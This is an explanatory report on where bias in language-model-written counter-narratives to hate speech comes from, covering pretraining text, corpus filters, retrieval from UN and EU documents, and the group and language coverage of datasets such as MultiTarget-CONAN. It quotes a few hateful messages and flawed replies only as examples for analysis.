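# Bias in counter-narratives written by language models: where it comes from, whom it affects and how to detect it

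## How language models write counter-narratives and what bias means here

A counter-narrative is a non-aggressive reply to hate speech that uses facts, arguments or another viewpoint. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have long written such replies as an alternative to having posts deleted. Since about 2020, researchers have also drafted them with language models, programs that produce text by predicting one word after another. The drafts vary in quality, which may depend on the group under attack or the form the attack takes. Few researchers have measured this directly, so much of the argument about causes relies on research into related tasks, such as detecting hate speech.

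### Hate speech and the reply to it

Hate speech has no binding legal definition. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) describes it as communicative attacks on people because of their real or perceived membership in a social group. The target group is the social group under attack, such as Muslims, women, migrants or disabled people. The type of hate speech is the form the hostility takes: an open insult, a threat, a false factual claim, an implied stereotype or coded language. The two vary separately, so one group can face a threat in one post and a sly joke in the next.

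*Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages* (Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues, 2021) quotes a message that says the world would be better without Muslims and accuses them of killing and raping children. Its example of a good reply says the world would be a darker place without Muslims and points to Muslim doctors, scientists, philanthropists and employers. Its example of a bad reply calls the message's writer "very stupid and dumb" and condemns them to hell. The bad reply also opposes the hateful message, but it doesn't count as a counter-narrative because it is abusive.

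Many papers call counter-narratives "counterspeech". *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the computing literature, found that researchers use the two words interchangeably, although social scientists use "counter-narrative" more broadly, to include challenges to dominant views in education or propaganda. "Counterspeech" sometimes has a broader meaning too. Obermaier and colleagues use it to include insults and mockery, which the definition used here excludes.

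### Who uses the replies

The main users are NGO operators. Chung and colleagues describe them as trained staff and volunteers who look for hateful conversations, identify the accounts behind them, and then report the post or answer it, mostly from fake profiles for their own safety. The work is slow and distressing. Chung and colleagues built them a tool that searched a database of replies written by NGO staff rather than generating new ones. It showed the four closest matches, and the operator could edit one or write another. In a trial with 112 operators in three countries, writing time fell significantly.

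Generated drafts have since replaced retrieved ones, and the operator still makes the final decision. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *HATEDEMICS wraps up, opening new paths against hate and disinformation* (2026) describes an EU-funded project that built such tools for NGO operators and fact-checkers. CESIE lists pilots in Italy, Malta, Poland and Spain.

Ordinary users can get similar help. Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, tested a browser extension that offers three editable suggestions. Their ten participants took 3.88 minutes per reply with the tool and 2.52 without it. Other participants rated the assisted replies higher on average for all five qualities. The writers answered the messages unaided first and then answered the same ones with the tool, so practice may explain part of the higher ratings.

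Generating counter-narratives without human involvement is technically easy. For *Echoes of Norms* (2026), a study of how bots influence bystanders, researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the bot's replies using eight set strategies. Most people who work on the problem advise against leaving the model unsupervised. Bonaldi and colleagues judged the risk of invented facts and abusive output too high, and two years later Obermaier and colleagues still recommend a "machine-in-the-loop", in which AI supports a person's judgement rather than replacing it.

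Field experiments on bots have had mixed results. Rogers, in *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech*, summarises a Twitter experiment by Bär and colleagues (2024) in which model-written replies reduced hate less than manually written ones, and users posted more hate after seeing the model-written replies. Rogers also reports a Reddit trial by Bilewicz and colleagues (2021) in which verbal aggression fell after a bot posing as a man answered aggressive comments. The errors models make are therefore a stronger reason to supervise them than the evidence that bots provoke people.

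### From pretraining to the edited reply

During pretraining, developers adjust a model's numerical weights until it predicts the words in a very large body of text well. The weights come to encode the associations in that text, including those between groups of people and traits.

Some developers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a much smaller set of examples of the task, in this case pairs of a hateful message and a reply. *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech* (Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues, 2022) compared five models fine-tuned on 4,003 pairs, with another 500 held back for adjusting the set-up and 500 for testing. A model fine-tuned on such pairs needs no instructions. Given a hateful message, it writes a reply in the style of the training pairs.

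Chat models also go through safety training. People or other models compare possible answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely, including refusing requests that look harmful. A request for a counter-narrative normally quotes the hate speech it is meant to answer, so it can look harmful itself.

The next step is the prompt, the text that the model receives when someone wants a reply. According to the literature review in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), most systems supply little beyond the hateful message. Others add much more. Schmidt and Koch's extension sends the user's own ideas and relation to the target group, a style, a length and five example pairs whose hateful messages resemble the new one. It also sends guidelines and safeguards, which take priority over everything else. The prompt in *Deconstructing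 Stereotypes* (2026) can include the implied statement, which is the stereotype behind the message written as a plain sentence, and a label marking the stereotype as explicit or implicit. For *Counter with Evidence!* (2026), annotators first recorded the type of hate speech, the target group and relevant evidence by hand, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote replies from those notes. Such additions matter for bias because they give the model information about the group or the hostility that it might otherwise miss.

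The model then assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a decoding method turns those probabilities into text. Beam search tracks several of the most likely partial sentences and outputs the most likely result it finds. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable words (40 in the experiments of Tekiroğlu and colleagues). Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to p (0.92 in the same experiments).

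Another setting, temperature, controls how random the draw is. If a word has raw score z, its probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, and near zero the model picks the most likely word almost every time. Schmidt and Koch chose 1.0 for variety, while *Deconstructing Stereotypes* used 0.01 so that others could reproduce its experiments.

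The last step is human editing. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, measured how much editing a prompted model's replies still need. They wrote 108 hateful messages containing misinformation and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write three replies to each: one under NGO guidelines, one under fact-checkers' guidelines, and one under a mixture of the two. Twelve NGO operators and 11 fact-checkers reviewed the 324 replies and left about 40% of them unchanged. NGO operators changed 73% of the replies written to their guidelines, while fact-checkers changed 45% of those written to theirs.

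Many of the cuts removed stock phrases such as "it's important to recognize". Six volunteers then compared 78 of the more heavily edited replies with the originals. They preferred the edited version in roughly two thirds of comparisons, whether they were judging naturalness, completeness or fit to the guidelines, though they often disagreed about individual pairs. Stronger models have appeared since, so the share of replies that need no editing may well be higher now.

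If a model's drafts about one group are worse, the public may never see the difference, because operators repair the drafts before publication. The operators who defend that group then do more work. This is an inference, since Martone and colleagues compare editing effort by guideline and profession, not by target group, but it is a reason to examine drafts as well as published replies.

### Fine-tuned GPT-2 and prompted chat models

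From 2020 to 2023, researchers typically used a fine-tuned GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, or another model from the same period. GPT-2 had no safety training and followed instructions poorly. What it wrote about a group depended heavily on a few thousand fine-tuning pairs, so the make-up of that dataset was the obvious possible cause of any differences between groups.

People who prompt a chat model for a counter-narrative don't train it themselves, so the output now depends mostly on pretraining text and safety training, both of which the company that built the model controls. Schmidt and Koch note that no method is best in every case, although large prompted models have outperformed smaller fine-tuned ones in some comparisons. Bonaldi and colleagues add that models without specific instructions use general strategies such as denouncing the message, so the wording of the prompt may also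 cause uneven quality.

The old datasets are still in use. Schmidt and Koch's extension takes the five examples in its prompt from Multitarget CONAN, a 2021 collection of 5,003 pairs that Tekiroğlu and colleagues also used for fine-tuning. When a message attacks a group that the collection lacks, the closest examples will be about a different group. But five examples in a prompt influence a large model far less than fine-tuning on thousands of pairs influenced GPT-2. Results from a fine-tuned GPT-2 are therefore good evidence of how datasets can cause bias, but only weak evidence of how much bias a current chat model has.

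### Neglect, poor service and justified difference

Bias in counter-narratives can take two forms. One is neglect, in which the model gives no reply or gives one that misses the hostility. Examples include refusing to answer and giving a friendly answer that treats a hateful joke as harmless.

The other is poor service, where the model responds to the hostility but the reply is vague, wrong, patronising or stereotyped. The expert raters who worked with Tekiroğlu and colleagues complained that lines such as "they are our brothers and sisters" turned up whatever the target group. Bonaldi and colleagues reproduce a machine draft that answers a message accusing transgender people of wanting to rape children. The draft said that hate crimes were down, and a human editor changed this to say that hate crimes against queer people had almost doubled since 2014. Bonaldi and colleagues also quote a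 worse reply, to a call for killing all Jews, which proposes "converting them to another religion" as an alternative and so accepts that Jews are a problem to be solved.

Either failure is bias only if it affects some groups more than others. A model that answers hate against every group with the same platitude is a bad tool, but it is not biased in this sense.

Not every difference between groups is a failure. Hate speech draws on local history, and the same group can face different stereotypes in different countries, so good replies differ in their facts and often in their tone. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, held focus groups with five NGOs that work against online gender-based violence. Participants from two of the NGOs said they would use sarcasm or shaming against someone with a large following, but a kinder tone with a young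 person at risk of radicalisation who posted the same words. Others described abuse in small communities and ethnic minority groups, where the perpetrator often knows the victim and spreads lies or private images to isolate them. Such abuse needs a different response than a pile-on by strangers does.

Comparing replies fairly therefore means checking whether each one answers its own message equally well, rather than expecting identical replies. This requires knowing which group the message attacks. Dinkar and colleagues found that about 43% of the research resources they reviewed never mention the target group.

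### The basic quality measures

Three of the common measures are human ratings, often on a scale from 1 to 5, and three are automatic.

- Suitableness is a rating of whether a reply fits the message and follows the guidelines for counter-narratives. It remains in use: Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, take it as one of four qualities on which they compare language models with human experts.
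- Specificity is a rating of how closely the reply's arguments fit the particular hateful message.
- Cogency is a rating of the amount and logical soundness of the supporting arguments.
- Word overlap counts the words and short word sequences that a reply shares with a reference reply, usually one that a person wrote or edited. BLEU and ROUGE are the usual formulas.
- Novelty measures how far a reply departs from the training replies. It builds on Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together.
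- Repetition rate is the share of short word sequences that occur more than once. Tekiroğlu and colleagues compute it across all of a model's replies, so it exposes stock phrases. In *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) the same name stands for repetition inside a single reply, and the two figures are not comparable.

These measures can conflict. When Tekiroğlu and colleagues compared decoding methods, beam search scored higher than top-k sampling for suitableness (3.94 against 3.16) but lower for specificity (2.50 against 2.72). Its repetition rate was also about twice as high (21.6 against 10.1). Raters found the safest wording the most acceptable, even though it engaged less with what the message said. A comparison between target groups that used only suitableness could therefore fail to show that one group gets mostly polite generalities.

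## What models learn about groups from pretraining text

If a model's pretraining text contained few facts about a group, the model may only be able to answer an attack on that group with a polite generality. If the group often appears in the text next to crime, money or illness, the model learns a stereotyped association. Developers also filter the text before training, which can remove much of the writing by or about minorities.

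In an invented example, someone posts that people with schizophrenia are dangerous and shouldn't live near schools. A model might answer, "They can't help being violent, and medication keeps them under control." This reply is sympathetic but implies that the accusation is true. Or the model might answer, "Nobody with schizophrenia has ever committed a violent crime." This reply counters the stereotype with a false claim, which a hostile reader could dismiss by citing one news story. Both replies are fluent and free of insults, so a rater who checked only the tone could pass either.

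### Stereotyped associations

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared one model's bias with the text it was pretrained on. The text was C4, a filtered copy of part of the web that Google used to train its T5 models. They put 294,000 questions to a descendant of T5. Each question forced a choice between two ethnicities without giving any relevant information, for example by asking whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. Of the 15 ethnicities tested, "Jewish" was among those the model favoured most and "Arab" among those it disfavoured most. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in the same paragraph as "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. This is a correlation, and Dodge and colleagues say they did not show a causal link.

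Recent models do very well on direct questions of this kind. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stereotypes persist when models write freely. Each prompt gave the main character one of 79 attributes, such as a particular religion or a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. That made 2,844 prompts in each of 10 languages. Twenty-three models each wrote a story of about 200 words for every prompt, producing over 650,000 stories. Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes from the stories.

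To find associations, Le Jeune and colleagues calculated a ratio called lift:

Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Here P(b | a) is the share of characters with attribute a who also have attribute b, and P(b) is the share of all the characters compared who have b. A lift of 2 means that b is twice as common among characters with a as among all the characters compared. They kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580 associations. A panel of 247 UK residents rated how far each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and those with a median rating of 4 or more out of 5 counted as harmful.

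Each of the 23 models produced 20 to 45 harmful associations and roughly 200 benign ones. All of them linked low income to little education, and non-binary people to the arts. Le Jeune and colleagues also list 12 models that disproportionately made characters in business, finance or law Jewish, with a lift of 8.8. Larger and more capable models did no better. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two languages, so testing only in English would miss many of them. The raters may also have missed some, since they all lived in one country and about 90% were White.

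A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues think the likely cause is that companies train their models on much the same text and use similar safety training, but they didn't test this. Some of the associations reflect real statistics. For example, people with low incomes have less schooling on average, and a model can learn that from accurate text.

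In *Navigating the Rabbit Hole*, Magu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) analysed 190,599 outputs from Mistral 7B, a small open model, to study what it writes when pushed towards hate. Each chain of outputs started from a sentence saying that the members of some religion, country or ethnic group are, or are not, nice people. They asked the model to make the sentence more toxic, then to do the same to each new output. None of the starting sentences mentioned mental health, yet the model went on to attack people with ADHD, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia.

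Magu and colleagues turned the chains into a network in which each attacked group is a node that links to the groups appearing in the next output. Only 195 of the 24,184 nodes were mental health groups, but these were easier to reach from the rest of the network than average (a closeness score of 0.71 against 0.63) and had over twice as many links, counting repeats. Once the model had attacked one mental health group, it was likely to attack others. About three quarters of these groups were in two clusters, one mostly of diagnoses and the other mostly of general terms such as "mental illness".

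The comparison is with the average of about 24,000 other labels, many of them rare, so it doesn't show that people with mental illnesses fare worse than Muslims or Jews. Magu and colleagues also found more stigma in the first output that attacked a mental health group than at the start of the same chain. The share of attacked groups that the text demeaned or marked out for discrimination was 70 percentage points higher in that output. This is weaker evidence, because that output had usually been through more rounds of "make it more toxic", which alone could have raised the share.

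### Whether the associations reach a counter-narrative

Neither study tests counter-narratives. Their findings would apply to counter-narratives only if the associations a model learns in pretraining affect what it writes when arguing against a stereotype, rather than when inventing a character or following an instruction to be toxic. Those associations would have to persist after safety training and despite the instructions in the prompt. They would also have to make replies about some groups worse than replies about others, in a text that may be only two sentences long.

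There is some evidence that stereotypes appear in short persuasive texts. In *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026), three models wrote messages about energy and climate for different audiences. Messages for men and young people stressed agency and innovation, while those for women and older people stressed warmth, care and tradition. But the study varied the intended reader, so it does not directly test how a model describes the group it defends in a counter-narrative.

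The effect may be weaker in counter-narratives because of the prompt. When Le Jeune and colleagues told models to avoid stereotypical depictions, harmful associations became less common, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference. A request for a counter-narrative resembles the first instruction, since it presents a hostile claim and asks the model to oppose it. The model is therefore less likely to repeat the stereotype in that claim than other stereotypes about the same group. For example, it could reject a conspiracy theory about Jews and then praise them for a supposed talent for finance.

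The mental health study is harder to apply to counter-narratives, because it used prompts for the opposite kind of text. It is a reason to include people with mental illnesses among the groups an audit covers, but not a basis for predicting how good the replies about them will be.

### Few facts about rarely discussed groups

Many counter-narratives depend on a fact, such as a crime rate or the text of a law. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on factual questions depends on how often the relevant information appears in its pretraining text. For each question, taken from one of several standard tests, the researchers counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. Accuracy rose with the number of documents, and they found evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on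 rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the text.

Models have improved a lot since 2022, so that estimate is weak evidence of how today's models perform. But in their review of the research, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that models still fail on rare and cultural knowledge, even though scaling has raised their average performance.

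Applying findings about factual questions to counter-narratives is an inference. A model that has learned few facts about a small community can respond to a lie about it with something vague or invented. An operator who belongs to the community may spot the invention, but one who doesn't would have to look it up. More text about a group doesn't always give a model better knowledge of it, because much of that text can come from people who despise the group.

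### What corpus filters remove

C4's developers deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, first drawn up to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that skipped this step, and sorted the pages by dialect with a statistical model trained on tweets and US census data. The filter removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

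The blocklist was more likely to delete pages containing terms for sexual orientation than pages containing any other identity terms examined. In a hand-checked sample of deleted pages, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. A blocklist also deletes pages that quote a slur to condemn it, which are among the closest things to counter-narratives on the web.

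Newer research finds that some filters remove a larger share of mentions of women, and others a larger share of mentions of men. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web pages collected in 2024 and counted the mentions of named people each removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source, removed far more text and mostly had the opposite effect. One that compared pages with a collection of links popular on Reddit removed 33.1% of mentions of Western women and 44.6% of mentions of Western men. A developer who applied both kinds of filter could end up with a larger share of text about women than before.

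Stranisci and Hardmeier looked only at people notable enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, also included general words for gender and origin. They analysed 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Of these, the C4 word list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It had flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

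These percentages are shares of sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they don't mean that filters remove three quarters of all text about transgender people. The results also depend on the filter. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, while a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities flagged 0.4%. The C4 list consists of sexual words, so the high figure may come largely from sexual advertising. Two annotators who checked 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, which may have raised that figure.

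*Data Caricatures* (2025) found that modern open corpora often under-represent and misrepresent African American English. It is hard to check whether the same is true of the corpora behind the leading chat models. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe their data filters in general terms or not at all.

Leaving everything in would cause other problems, since the raw web contains a lot of hate. But removing hate also has a drawback for counter-narratives, because a model has to recognise hostility before it can answer it. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite an experiment by Longpre and colleagues (2024) in which models trained on text without toxic content became worse at recognising toxicity.

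### Retrieval from UN and EU documents

Users can supply facts that a model lacks. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the message and adds them to the prompt. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that retrieval made accuracy less dependent on the pretraining text.

*Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* applies retrieval to counter-narratives, using 32,792 documents from the United Nations and the European Union. The system finds the three passages closest to the hateful message, has a model summarise each in two sentences, then asks for a reply of at most two sentences based on the summaries. One example was a reply to the claim that Jews control Hollywood. Without retrieval, GPT-4o mini wrote about harmful stereotypes and the "rich tapestry of talent" in film. With retrieval,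 it compared the claim to *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, though it still ended with a platitude.

Twenty-six volunteers rated replies to ten messages. Retrieval raised GPT-4o mini's average score for factuality from 1.89 to 2.41 on a three-point scale. The volunteers judged its replies effective 191 times out of 260 with retrieval, compared with 148 without. The other three models tested also improved on both measures. A language model acting as judge preferred GPT-4o mini's retrieval-based replies in 4,223 of 5,003 comparisons, but it was instructed to favour replies with more facts, which partly determined the result.

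Retrieval doesn't stop a model from adding claims that aren't in the retrieved text. A separate program estimated the probability that the retrieved summaries supported each reply, contradicted it or did neither. For GPT-4o mini with the best search method, the averages were 0.31 for support, 0.04 for contradiction and 0.65 for neither.

Volunteers who belonged to at least one of the groups attacked in the ten messages judged 43% of replies effective without retrieval and 68% with it, compared with 53% and 71% for the other volunteers. None of the volunteers identified as Jewish or disabled. The paper's two breakdowns of the quality ratings contradict each other about which volunteers gave lower scores, so the effectiveness figures are safer to use.

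The collection also has large gaps. The table shows the number of documents for each group and how often an LLM judge preferred the system's replies to those of a rival system by Wilk and colleagues (2025) that draws on news and web searches.

| Target group | UN documents | EU documents | Comparisons won against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 8,040 | 13 | 61.2% of 232 |
| People of colour | 4,840 | 38 | 53.2% of 109 |
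| Migrants | 3,784 | 61 | 56.8% of 310 |
| Disabled people | 1,718 | 20 | 69.4% of 36 |
| Muslims | 406 | 11 | 55.2% of 518 |
| Jews | 178 | 29 | 50.0% of 204 |
| LGBT+ people | 164 | 22 | 64.0% of 164 |

The collection has over 40 times as many documents about women as about LGBT+ people, yet the system did slightly better for LGBT+ people. Across the seven groups, the rank correlation between the number of documents and the system's share of wins is zero. Seven groups are too few to show whether the number of documents matters, and the share of wins also depends on the rival's replies, which may be better for some groups than for others. Still, a few detailed reports may be enough for a group. In a smaller test with ten messages about each group, every search for a message attacking Muslims returned at least one passage from an EU document, even though the collection has only 11 EU documents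 filed under Muslims.

Groups with no documents in the collection are a bigger concern. The researchers built it from lists of search terms, none of which names Roma, Indigenous peoples or castes. The terms for disability include autism and Down syndrome but not schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Broad terms such as "ethnic minorities" or "mental disability" will have brought in some relevant texts. If the collection has no texts about a group, the system still returns the three closest passages, however distant, and the prompt requires the model to use them. The model could then defend one group with facts about another.

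## Which groups and languages the datasets cover

Most datasets that researchers use to fine-tune and test models cover the same few groups, and most are in English. Roma are rare in these datasets, and the UN and EU collection may barely cover them either. In their 2024 comparison of 20 datasets, Bonaldi and colleagues mention Roma in connection with only one, MultiTarget-CONAN, whose creators ended up counting them under "other".

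### The main datasets

The oldest dataset in the table below, CONAN, covers only Muslims. *Basque and Spanish Counter Narrative Generation* (Bengoetxea, Chung and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 100 NGO operators contributed to it and that collecting the pairs took over 500 hours of work. Non-experts then wrote two paraphrases of each reply. The web page that hosts CONAN, *Counter-narratives datasets to fight hate speech*, also offers three English datasets on several groups. The one with the most pairs is MultiTarget-CONAN, which Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues built with GPT-2 and human reviewers (*Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, 2021).

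Two other datasets reuse parts of it. *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* (Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues, 2022) draws on its pairs for DIALOCONAN, a set of invented conversations between a hater and an NGO operator. *The First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (Bonaldi, Vallecillo-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) uses its hateful messages in ML-MTCONAN-KN, a dataset in four languages. Two other papers cover non-European languages: Mandarin in *PANDA* (Bennie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and Persian in *ParsCN* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026).

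| Dataset | Languages | Size | Groups attacked | Who wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONAN (2019) | English, French, Italian | 4,078 pairs; 14,988 with paraphrases and translations | Muslims | NGO operators |
| MultiTarget-CONAN (2021) | English | 5,003 pairs | Disabled people, Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims, people of colour, women, "other" | NGO operators (first 880 pairs), then GPT-2 with human editing |
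| Knowledge-grounded set (2021) | English | 195 pairs | Muslims, women, Jews, gay people, targets of racism | One expert, using retrieved text |
| DIALOCONAN (2022) | English | 3,059 dialogues | Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims, people of colour, women | NGO operators (222 starting dialogues), then software with human editing |
| CONAN-EUS (2024) | Basque, Spanish | 6,654 pairs in each | Muslims | CONAN's writers, in corrected machine translation |
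| PANDA (2025) | Mandarin | 785 pairs reviewed of 2,974 planned | No counts by group | Several language models, with human selection and editing |
| ML-MTCONAN-KN (2025) | English, Italian, Spanish, Basque | 596 pairs in each | Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, people of colour, women | One annotator, using retrieved text; translated from English |
| ParsCN (2026) | Persian | 1,100 pairs | Six categories: religion, race, gender, politics, occupation, nationality | Three annotators (450 pairs), translated replies (150), language models for most of the rest |

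A dataset can be less varied than its number of pairs suggests. CONAN's 6,654 English pairs contain only 523 distinct hateful messages and 4,041 distinct replies. According to Bonaldi and colleagues, a 2023 system by Gupta and colleagues, who created the IntentCONAN dataset, can make a reply informative, denouncing, questioning, positive or humorous. This makes the replies more varied but doesn't add any groups.

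Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, people of colour and women each appear in at least four of the eight datasets, and Muslims in at least five. Only MultiTarget-CONAN has a category for disabled people, and none has a separate category for people with mental illnesses. The survey also lists a Reddit collection by Hassan and Alikhani (2023) that covers disabled people but has only 250 counter-narratives.

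The list of groups partly reflects who collected the data and when. Two of the Twitter collections in the survey cover only hate against Asian people during the COVID-19 pandemic. DIALOCONAN covers six groups, chosen before anyone wrote a dialogue. It leaves out disabled people, even though MultiTarget-CONAN had 220 pairs about them.

Language coverage is just as uneven. Fifteen of the 20 datasets in the survey are only in English, and the other five use French, Italian or Spanish, in some cases alongside English. Since the survey, researchers have added Basque, Mandarin and Persian, and Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity mention IndicCONAN (2024), which covers Indian languages.

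### Translation keeps the original groups

Writing thousands of replies in a new language is expensive, so researchers often translate an English dataset instead. For CONAN-EUS, Bengoetxea and colleagues put CONAN's 6,654 English pairs through Google Translate and had professional translators correct the results. The translators changed 89% of the distinct replies in Basque and 16% of those in Spanish. In one case, the software had translated "free" in "free from conflict" as "free of charge". The translated pairs, like the originals, are all about Muslims.

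Of CONAN's 6,654 English pairs, 2,790 had themselves been translated from the French and Italian parts of the dataset. An argument written for French readers could therefore have been translated into English and then into Basque.

Translated data helps a model write in the new language. Bengoetxea and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model, and scored its Basque replies by word overlap with the reference replies. It scored 6.49 after training on the corrected Basque pairs, 4.58 with uncorrected ones and 2.81 with English ones. But the test messages, like the training messages, were about Muslims, so the improvement doesn't show that the model could answer hate in Basque against any other group.

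The four-language dataset uses hateful messages from MultiTarget-CONAN. For each message, a program searched news articles and Wikipedia for relevant sentences. An annotator used them to write a reply in English, or discarded the message if none helped. Software then translated the message and reply into Italian, Spanish and Basque, and people corrected the translations.

The resulting dataset has no pairs labelled as about Muslims or disabled people, although Muslims are the largest group in MultiTarget-CONAN, with 1,335 pairs. *The First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* gives no reason for leaving them out. The rule about discarding messages could have made a group smaller, but it's unlikely to have removed every pair about Muslims, so the omission was probably deliberate. The same five groups carried over into all four languages.

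The dataset also shows how translation can keep a reference to another country's laws. One message calls for banning Judaism "from our land". The English reply says that the First Amendment protects freedom of religion. The Italian, Spanish and Basque versions say the same, although the First Amendment is part of the US Constitution and has no force in Italy or Spain. The translation is accurate, so a corrector looking for language errors would have no reason to change it.

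The 2022 DIALOCONAN paper warned that even a claim common everywhere, such as "migrants steal our jobs", may need a different answer in each country because laws, economic conditions and statistics differ.

Annotators can also judge translated messages differently. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* reused 496 pairs per language from ML-MTCONAN-KN and had annotators label the messages again. They marked 434 of the English messages as explicit hate speech, but only 379 of the Italian and 303 of the Spanish. Translation may have softened some messages, or the annotators for each language may have applied different standards. The paper also lists Muslims among the groups in the dataset, which conflicts with the counts published by the dataset's creators.

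Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity adapted messages to the local culture as well as translating them. They started from PHATE, a set of 7,000 Persian tweets, and wanted 100 messages in each of six categories. PHATE had only 20 usable messages about gender and 30 about race, so they added 80 about women and 70 about people of colour from MultiTarget-CONAN. Native speakers then replaced Western themes with local ones, for example by turning general racial slurs into messages about regional ethnic tensions. Human raters scored the adapted pairs about as highly as the Persian originals.

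This is better than plain translation, and PHATE's categories include groups that the English datasets lack, such as Afghans, Kurds and Azeris. But some imported concerns remain. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity's example of hate based on nationality attacks Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, for wanting to bring 10,000 Somalis to Canada, and few Persian speakers in Iran are likely to need a counter-narrative to that.

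### How MultiTarget-CONAN came to focus on Muslims

MultiTarget-CONAN started with a longer list of groups than it ended with. Fanton and colleagues built it by human-in-the-loop collection, in which a model proposes examples, people accept, edit or discard them, and the model is then retrained on the results. The process had five steps:

1. With help from an NGO expert, the researchers listed typical hateful messages about nine groups: disabled people, Jews, overweight people, LGBT+ people, Muslims, women, people of colour, Roma and migrants. Twenty experts from two NGOs answered messages from the list and wrote pairs of their own, which produced 880 pairs in about a month.
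2. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on these seed pairs.
3. They gave the model only a marker that opens a hateful message, and it wrote new pairs, each with a hateful message and a reply.
4. Three trained reviewers accepted, edited or discarded each pair and labelled the group it attacked.
5. Once the reviewers had accepted 500 pairs (620 the first time), the researchers added these to the training data and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 on everything collected so far.

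Steps 3 to 5 ran four times and brought the total to 3,000 pairs. The table shows how the new pairs changed from version to version. The imbalance degree measures how far the division among groups is from equal shares.

| Version | New pairs | Imbalance degree | Proposals accepted | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (seed) | 880 | 2.2 | – | – |
| 2 | 620 | 3.222 | 37.3% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 500 | 3.214 | 35.9% | 5.0 |
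| 4 | 500 | 3.319 | 52.7% | 5.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 4.485 | 61.0% | 8.0 |

The reviewers' work became more efficient as the dataset became less balanced, so tracking their workload alone would not have revealed the problem. By version 5, reviewers were accepting 61% of the model's proposals, up from 37% in version 2, and the pairs they accepted needed less editing. But over half of the pairs in that version were about Muslims. The shares for Jews, migrants and disabled people had shrunk, while those for the other groups stayed roughly stable. Fanton and colleagues expected further rounds to be even more unbalanced.

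The likely cause is a feedback loop. The prompt in step 3 didn't name a group, so the model's probabilities determined whom each new message attacked. A group with many training pairs got more new pairs, which made it even more common in the next round of training. Between versions 2 and 5, the repetition rate rose more for hateful messages (from 6.5 to 15.6) than for replies (from 2.4 to 5.7).

The reviewers' decisions may also have contributed. They reported that the pairs they accepted without changes tended to be short and stereotyped, with replies such as "you cannot say this about an entire religion". That reply works for an attack on Muslims but not for one on disabled people. If the model had more acceptable stock replies for some groups than for others, reviewers would have kept more pairs about those groups even if the proposals had been balanced. Fanton and colleagues don't report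 acceptance rates by group, so readers can't separate the two causes. Calculating those rates would have required labelling the discarded proposals as well.

### What the imbalance degree measures

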